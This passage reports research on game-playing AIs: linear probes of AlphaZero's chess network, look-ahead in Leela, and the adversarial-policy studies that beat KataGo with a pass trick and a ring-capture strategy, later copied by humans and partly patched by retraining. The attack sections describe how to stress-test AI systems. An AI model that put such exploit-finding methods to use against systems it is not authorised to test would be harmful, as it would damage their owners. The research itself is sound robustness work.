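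CECP seems to work by adapting to its partner. The researchers could use the network's internal activity to tell, better than chance, whether its partner was an early, half-trained or fully trained program. In one position, CECP put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled enough to help fill it. With a less skilled partner, it used the onion to complete another pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

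### When the human convention has to come from people

A program can adapt to a partner's convention if it has practised with something similar and has time to recognise it. In a ring-shaped kitchen, players can go in only two directions. If both are equally likely, the chance that 32 separately trained partners all go the same way is about one in two billion, so the program will almost certainly practise with both. Twenty independent choices of this kind, however, allow more than a million combinations, far more than 32 partners can cover. A program could learn to recognise each choice separately, but only if its training partners sometimes used the human option. In a language, the options are practically endless, and at a road junction there may be no time to learn from a first mistake.

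In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that nobody had shown that methods without human data could compete with people in large cooperative games. The newer studies have improved results in small kitchens, which are a weak test of conventions. In games as complex as Diplomacy, the best evidence still favours learning conventions from human examples.

Training a program to play compatibly with people may not take much human data or a strong penalty for departing from human play. Half an hour of human driving data cut collisions with recorded drivers by almost half, even though the data was so noisy that replaying the drivers' actions in the simulator often sent cars off the road. How long the human influence lasts seems to matter more. The Diplomacy programs that only started from human play drifted away from it, while Diplodocus, which was trained with a penalty throughout, became much stronger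 and still predicted human moves well.

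## Looking inside the networks for human concepts

Two players can make the same move for different reasons, so researchers have also examined what a program's network computes when choosing a move. AlphaZero's chess network passes each position through 20 blocks of layers, and every block produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether they could detect human concepts such as king safety in these numbers.

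### How a probe works

Their method, linear probing, fits a simple formula to the activations after one block:

estimate = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b

The aᵢ are the activations. The researchers choose the weights wᵢ and the constant b so that the estimates come as close as possible to the concept's true values, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The network itself doesn't change. A penalty on the weights makes the probe rely on a small share of the activations. The probe then gets a score on 30,000 new positions:

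r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) ÷ (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that is no better than guessing the average gets 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that flipping a coin gets 0.

The probe has to be simple because the board already contains all the information. A powerful enough formula could work out king safety from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. A linear probe can only add up a fixed contribution from each input. Suppose the concept is whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. On the raw board, a linear probe can add one amount for a rook on one square and another for a queen on a different square, but it can't account for whether a piece between them blocks the attack. If a linear probe succeeds on the activations,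 the network has already combined the positions of the pieces to work out whether the queen can be captured.

McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran each fit on the raw board and on a network with random weights. Many concepts scored low on both. As a further check, they fitted probes to random targets, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

### What AlphaZero's network contained

The researchers took many of their concepts from the formula Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions. The formula has separate scores for features such as material (the total value of the pieces), mobility and threats. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, including forks, pins and various pawn formations.

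Probes could recover many of these concepts from the trained network. By the tenth block, they predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its other scores, with an r² above 0.75. They also did well at detecting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. Because the program was trained from scratch, this is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for concepts that matter to winning.

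Most of the concepts appeared suddenly during training, with scores often staying low until about step 32,000 of a million and then rising quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climbed over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. Part of this climb occurs because information crosses the board only gradually, so the network needs several blocks to work out a bishop's long move. The same limit may have delayed AlphaGo Zero in learning ladders.

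*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer first version of the paper, also reports probing a second training run that started from different random weights. The concepts developed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the first run's results were a fluke.

Probes did poorly on several concepts that concern pawns, such as how many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their bishop. This may be a limitation of the probe, because tracking many pawns may take many activations and the penalty discourages using that many. Scores for threats, and for Stockfish's version of material, peaked in early blocks and then fell. The network may discard this information after using it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

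### Material first, king safety later

To see how the concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues used them to predict the output of the value network:

predicted value = tanh(Σ wⱼcⱼ + b)

Here the cⱼ are the concepts' values in a position, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A large weight means the concept helps to predict AlphaZero's evaluation. When the researchers used only the difference in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled after about 128,000 steps close to the values people teach beginners, usually 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

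They then tried six broader concepts, averaging over three training runs. Material and space had measurable weights after 2,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats had measurable weights only after 8,000, and these grew substantially from 32,000 onwards. Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces early, before subtler ideas such as an exposed king.

Before he saw the other results, Kramnik reached a similar conclusion by looking at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. That version underestimated attacks on its king by the version from step 64,000. By step 128,000, AlphaZero could better judge which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended well and won.

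### Openings took a different path

AlphaZero's choice of first move did not follow human history. An untrained network gives all 20 legal first moves about the same probability. After a million steps, AlphaZero's preferences were as varied as a choice between about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the variety was equivalent to only 1.3 moves, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the figure for top players had risen to 3.7. (These numbers are two to the power of the entropies in the paper, which fell from 4.32 to 2.86 bits for AlphaZero and rose from 0.33 to 1.87 for people.)

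AlphaZero narrowed its options while people widened theirs. This is partly because AlphaZero's record begins with random play, whereas the human record begins with 135 surviving games by people who already knew how to play. AlphaZero's training games also included deliberate randomness, which keeps some variety in its preferences.

A better comparison comes from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two main third moves. One is a small pawn advance, a6, and the other is the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it, and many now consider the two moves equally good. Four training runs of AlphaZero gave them these probabilities:

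| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each run strongly preferred one of the two moves, but which one depended on chance, as you would expect if the moves are equally good. Depending on the run, anyone who compared just one with human games could have concluded that AlphaZero played this opening very much as humans do or very differently.

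### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged both problems in 2021. The remedy is to change the activations and see whether the program's move changes.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether AlphaZero uses human concepts to choose moves. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activation space and shifted the activations slightly in that direction. They gave the network puzzles that human experts had grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each. Amplifying a concept could help the network solve more of the puzzles on its theme. The improvement was greatest for the concepts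 the researchers had captured most accurately, which suggests that the network uses these concepts to choose moves.

More detailed experiments tested for look-ahead, the human habit of thinking through an opponent's reply and what to do next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers disturb the activations for one square at a time.

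The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes there until White's next turn.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. They picked alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land reduced the correct move's probability by an average equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50%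 to 37%.

In another test, the researchers blocked a single path that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's, by setting to zero one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information flows between squares. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as cutting a 50% probability to 18%. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

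This is strong evidence that the network uses look-ahead in these puzzles, but the puzzles are not typical positions. Most involve a sacrifice that the opponent captures at once, and the effects were weaker in the puzzles that don't. The network had also learned to predict the results of an earlier version's tree search, so training directly encouraged it to anticipate what a search would find.

Two later studies examined the same behaviour. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how it does this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network loses the right answer, to find out whether look-ahead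 had failed or something else had overridden it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. People also sometimes choose a habitual move over one they have calculated, though nobody has shown that the mechanisms are alike.

### What a list of human concepts leaves out

A probe can only detect concepts that researchers choose to look for. McGrath and colleagues took their concepts from human chess theory and the code of a human-written engine, so their success doesn't show how much of the network is human-like. They also broke the activations down without a list of concepts, into 36 patterns for each of the 20 blocks. Some were easy to interpret, such as the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained.

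The unexplained part could contain non-human concepts or human ones that nobody has programmed. The errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score give an example of the second kind. Among the most extreme errors, the researchers found that in all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, which any player would notice. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

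The positions also came from human games. A concept that a probe detects in them may fail in positions people rarely reach, and strong Go networks do misjudge large groups that form a ring.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's own plans rather than a list of human ideas. They published the final version of their work in the journal PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their procedure had five steps:

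1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The stronger version presumably learned the difference late in training.
2. Run AlphaZero's search, and record the line of play it prefers and some worse alternatives.
3. Find a direction v in the activations that separates them. The method chooses the v with the smallest total weight for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one.
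4. Test whether the concept is teachable. Train an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and see whether it then chooses the full program's move more often in new positions of the same kind.
5. Test whether the concept is new. Try to rebuild v from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games, then from patterns in grandmasters' games, and keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the closer match.

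The fourth step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than one in fifty survived. "New" has a narrow meaning here because both sets of games went through AlphaZero's network, which had trained on games like its own. A concept can count as new because people rarely reach the positions where it applies, even if they would understand it immediately.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

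Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players, took part in the study. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without a name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

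| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. But their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept.

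The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have done better in the second test because they had learned to expect strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge, or because the new puzzles were easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four per concept in each test, the difficulty could still have differed by chance. When they taught a weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared it with one that had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar control for the grandmasters would have had some of them study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

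The players' comments suggest what they learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought out a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but it works here because the pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but combining them for a slow, long-term advantage was unusual. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of the four new ones afterwards.

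Another concept, gaining space while behind in material, was harder to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards, rejecting a pawn advance because the opponent could keep the extra material. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often ranks familiar considerations differently from people, putting space and active pieces ahead of material and a safe king.

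AlphaZero shares many human concepts, and it probably has some ideas that even the best players lacked but could partly learn. Most of the examples look more like new combinations and priorities than a foreign way of thinking about chess. Some differences may reflect AlphaZero's circumstances rather than its concepts. In one drawn position, it chose a move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster remarked that practically no one would play it, because a human opponent might still go wrong.

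## Programs trained to beat KataGo, and the people who copied them

Researchers can find positions that a program badly misjudges by training a second program to look for them. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues did this with KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call KataGo the victim and the second program the adversary. The adversary follows the ordinary rules of Go, but its training rewards it for beating this one opponent.

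### Training against one opponent

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's own training method to train an adversary against it. In self-play, both players change during training, but the researchers froze KataGo's weights, so a trick that beat it once would probably beat it again. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

They also changed the tree search. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search took those replies from KataGo's network instead. Suppose a move loses to one good answer, but KataGo's network gives that answer only a 2% probability. An ordinary search would probably find the answer and reject the move. The adversary's search picks that answer only about once in 50 tries, so it rates the move by how KataGo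 is likely to reply.

This method requires running the victim's network on any chosen position, which anyone can do with a free program like KataGo. It does not require reading the network's weights. The predictions were imperfect because they came from KataGo's network alone, while the real victim often searched before moving. The researchers also tried simulating the victim's search, but this multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits.

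The adversary started from random weights, partly so that it would explore for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly stronger KataGo. A program that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers trained it against increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary first played an early, weak one, then moved to the next when it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, the researchers increased that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

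### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It took one corner and left a few stones scattered around the rest of the board, where KataGo had far more territory. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

This worked because of how the rules count dead stones. Human players would agree to remove the scattered stones, and KataGo would win easily. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the stones stayed on the board. An empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player under these rules, so KataGo got no points for most of its territory.

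KataGo had trained under versions of these rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional settings for human-style scoring, so passing was a real mistake. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86. But a person might also have passed there, thinking the game was won. The attack is therefore weak evidence about whether KataGo judges groups of stones as people do.

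The adversary was also easy to stop. It could not beat KataGo when KataGo used 32 or more visits. Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost every game. The patch created a small weakness, however. Another adversary learned to set up positions in which whoever moves first loses stones, so KataGo should pass but the patch forbids it.

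### A ring of stones, move by move

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman with a little over 128 visits per move.

1. White, the adversary, plays poor moves from the start. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage.
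2. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edge and lets Black dominate the centre.
3. At move 74, White begins to surround the black stones that enclose the small group. This takes more than a hundred moves, and Black's stones meanwhile join up into a complete ring.
4. Until move 189, Black can still save the ring with simple moves that even someone who has played for a few months might find. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White's move 189 makes the capture certain.
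5. Play continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no way to make up the loss.

Black can usually take its time capturing a dead group, but not here, because the ring sits between white stones inside and outside it, and White is filling the ring's liberties. Black could save the ring by capturing the group inside, capturing some of the stones outside, or connecting it to another black group.

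In games like this one, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. In six sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's network lost heavily to the adversary, by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

The adversary learned to build rings without being told to. Early in training, it beat weak versions of KataGo in various ways, with no consistent plan that Pelrine could identify. It then learned to surround large groups that were about to run out of liberties, but most of these groups were not rings. It settled on rings in the second half of its training.

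As the adversary developed these attacks, it became worse at beating one of the weakest KataGo networks. According to Pelrine, this was because the network played many defensive moves without seeing whether it needed them, much as human beginners do, and some happened to save the large group. So in these positions a weak program could do better than a strong one by being more cautious.

### How much search helps

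Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, which used 600 visits per move, against KataGo with different amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but a superhuman player should hardly ever lose to an opponent this weak.

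Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. Much of that computing went to KataGo's searches near the end of the adversary's training. A version from about halfway through, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move.

More search helps KataGo. Pelrine chose ten positions from lost games where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also trained against deeper searches, and it learned to set traps that become inescapable longer before the capture. In games against 10 million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 moves in games between an earlier adversary and a victim that searched much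 less. In five positions from games with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. The team also put it on the Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at about the level of a novice. These tests slightly understate its strength, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when its opponent was human.

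The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The researchers therefore had not simply trained a stronger Go player. This circle is also surprising because earlier work had suggested that such circles become rare among skilled players in games like Go.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the weakness was specific to KataGo by playing the same adversary against two other superhuman programs that had learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, although it had never played either program before and its search still predicted KataGo's moves. In an online discussion, Wang argued that normally only a player at least as strong as a top professional could win this often against such programs, yet the adversary loses to him. He added that two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, also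 misjudged test positions with rings, though this alone does not prove that an opponent could lead them into such positions.

Timbers and colleagues separately used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games against the copy's network alone and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues put the copy's level at 800 visits between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman.

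### Beating KataGo by hand

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then tried the attack himself, without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096.

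He then gave JBXKata005 three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two stones when he beat KataGo.

The attack was harder to set up in the nine-stone game, because the program's handicap stones already surrounded the place where Pelrine needed his inner group. By move 141 he had enclosed the ring, but so loosely that the program could easily have made it safe or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he arranged the stones so that the move that completed the ring was also KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake is therefore sometimes failing to protect the ring later, rather than making it.

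Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. None of these people needed the adversary's search or a memorised sequence of moves. A program found the strategy by trial and error, but people can clearly understand it, since a person could learn it from game records well enough to use it in different positions. It would be expected to fail because any competent opponent would see the danger, which is probably why few people would have thought of trying it against a superhuman program.

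### Training KataGo to defend itself

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. He spent several hours preparing examples by hand, including pairs in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from such positions.

The training worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won 5.9% of 2,000 games against KataGo's network alone and none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them slightly differently. In one sample game, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of near a corner.

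Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* By then Wu had also added ring positions found by online players, and the special positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. A retrained adversary still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from that attack in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate had dropped to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary that made larger, longer rings and won 75% of games. They also found an attack that needed no ring.

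They then designed a more systematic defence. They took the KataGo network of June 2022, before any special training, and trained it to beat the original adversary. Next they trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and repeated both steps for nine rounds. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would keep its ability to play normally.

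Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games with 256 visits, and remained good at beating the earlier ones. The researchers held back the ninth adversary for the final test, so KataGo never trained against it. They also trained a fresh attacker, starting from a version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, to simulate an attack on the finished program by someone who had not followed the earlier rounds.

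| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Retrained, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Retrained, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
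| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

The shares include the computing that went into each attacker's predecessors. The original adversary's share is 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. For the nine-round network, KataGo's total includes the computing used to train the adversaries it practised against.

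The defences did help. No new attacker matched the original's 97% at 4,096 visits, and the fresh attacker almost stopped winning once KataGo searched that much. The table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because each row depends on how well that attacker's training went, which was hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for a long time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so an attacker that gets stuck does not prove that a network is safe.

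Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing on the adversaries as on training KataGo. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence, if someone could find the attacks with less computing. The nine-round version had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended network it started from won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

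KataGo's training carried over poorly from one ring to the next, and this is the most telling result on whether its strategies resemble human ones. The nine adversaries varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. To a person these are minor differences, and capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties works against all of them. Someone who had learned to stop one version could almost certainly stop the rest. KataGo learned to stop the versions it had practised against but then lost to new ones. A Go program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer, was also vulnerable.

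The extra training made KataGo harder for people to beat. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the new attacks against the December 2023 network, even though the network used only 512 visits. The larger ring was easier to copy, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

There seem to be no published tests of this kind on KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test a larger, stronger type that the KataGo project began releasing that month. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, written in December 2025, still cites the original win rate of more than 97%. It is therefore unknown whether the KataGo that Shin played in July 2026 would also lose to a newly trained adversary.

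### What ordinary matches miss

People had used KataGo as a practice partner and to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A weakness can go unexploited for that long if ordinary games rarely reach it. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. A match of 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of never reaching it, but an opponent that can steer the game there could win almost every time.

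An ordinary opponent has little reason to steer the game toward such positions. The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap, which would be a terrible plan against anyone who noticed. Strong human players avoid such plans, and self-play discourages them as long as both copies can punish them or neither discovers that they work. KataGo's training fell far short of the ideal self-play that would remove such weaknesses. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

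The comparison may be unfair to KataGo. The adversary was trained for about a million games against an opponent that never changed, and no human has been tested that way. A professional who forgot every game might also keep falling for the same trick. Real players adapt, and most would be wary of rings after losing to one or two, while Pelrine could beat the same program repeatedly with the same plan.

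Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a test based on the kind of mistake a program makes rather than on whether it loses. In this test, an observer who knows where the program is about to go wrong lets a person of ordinary skill choose the move at that point. If that person would reliably do much better, without being told what is coming, the program has failed in a way that a human would not. KataGo fails this test even when the person is an amateur.

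This is strong evidence that some of KataGo's mistakes are unlike human ones, but it can't show how common such mistakes are, because the adversary's training selects for the positions that KataGo handles worst. KataGo's usual mistakes may be more like human ones, since Shin beat it by calculating well in a fight, as professionals do against each other.

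## Why Go networks misjudge groups that form a ring

The ring attack beats KataGo and several other Go programs, so they probably share a flaw. Wu, KataGo's main developer, thinks the networks learned a way of counting a group's liberties that works for nearly every shape but goes wrong when the group closes into a large ring. In an online discussion, he put his confidence in this hypothesis at more than 70%.

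### Counting liberties step by step

KataGo's network is mostly convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information from each point on the board to its neighbours. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. *Extra Networks*, a download page on KataGo's website, warns that one small network's six blocks of layers are too few for it to process the whole board at once, so it may be weak with very large groups.

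Under this restriction, an easy way to count liberties is to pass running totals along the stones of a group. Suppose a total of three arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty to the north. The network then passes a total of four to the west. Other totals travel in the opposite direction, so at each stone the network can add up the liberties on both sides.

This works for a line of stones, and for a group that branches like a tree, because the count for each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, a total can travel round and return to the stone where it started. The network then counts the same liberties again, unless the message also records where they came from.

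A hypothetical group of 12 stones has six liberties, one at every second stone. For simplicity, the liberty totals move in only one direction.

| Steps | Total at the last stone of a line | Total at any stone of a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 |
| 36 | 6 | 18 |

The total stops at the correct answer in the line, but grows by six on every lap of the ring. This is an illustration, and nobody has measured such totals inside KataGo. But the June 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a message to go round a ring of this size more than once.

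Overcounting liberties would explain why KataGo defends its rings too late. Suppose it is Black's turn, the black ring really has six liberties, and Black needs four moves to capture the white group inside. White fills one liberty per turn, so Black can play elsewhere twice and still capture in time. If the network counted 12 liberties, Black would seem to have eight moves to spare. Searching further ahead doesn't reliably correct the mistake, because the search uses the same network to evaluate every position it reaches before the capture.

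A correct method would have to keep track of which parts of the ring it had already counted. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity, and training does little to reward it because large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare. He estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and in top professional play a notable case comes up only every few years. Even if KataGo's miscounting decided every such game, correcting it would change at most one result in 1,000. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, but they cause no trouble because a few layers of the network can take in the whole shape.

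Two features of KataGo complicate this account. Its network also has components that gather information from the whole board within a single layer, though a summary of the whole board may not reveal which liberties belong to which group. The more serious problem is that KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network receives the correct count when a ring is nearly captured. Yet its estimate of who is winning often changes only one move before the capture. Miscounting therefore can't be the whole error, and something in the network must also outweigh the correct count. Wu acknowledges that the details of his explanation may be wrong, but he still expects local layers and scarce data to be the main reason.

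### What happens when the ring is broken

Wu's strongest evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. He broke the ring so that the outer group no longer linked back to itself, but kept the inner group surrounded. KataGo then judged the positions correctly. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were outside it or between it and the inner group. One participant in the discussion doubted the hypothesis because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, since those problems contain no large ring.

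*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes similar tests with even smaller changes. In a position from a real game, the researchers changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This left the best moves and every group's status and liberties the same, and altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers also looked at what changed inside the network, where each layer has 256 channels and each channel is a grid with one activation for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was closed. The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one ring position to two versions of KataGo, only one of which had trained on rings. As a check, they made a small change to a position whose ring was already broken,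 and these channels showed nothing unusual.

Part of the network therefore responds to whether the ring is closed, and training on rings changes that same part. But the study doesn't show that this part counts liberties. The two versions of KataGo began to differ clearly at around layer 16, and more strongly from layer 21, so the difference at layer 26 may be a result of the error rather than its source. A difference that covers the whole board also looks more like a judgement about who is winning than a count of one group's liberties.

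A direct test would be to find the liberty count inside the network and check whether it grows with each lap around the ring. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, thought it probably wouldn't be that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works, but added that a team that had looked into a related problem about counting liberties hadn't got very far.

### Convolution, self-play or too few examples

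Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the error by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. Each layer of a transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board directly, so a count doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. The program learned by self-play, as KataGo did, and the researchers estimate that it reached the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits per move. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the program won two of three games against professionals.

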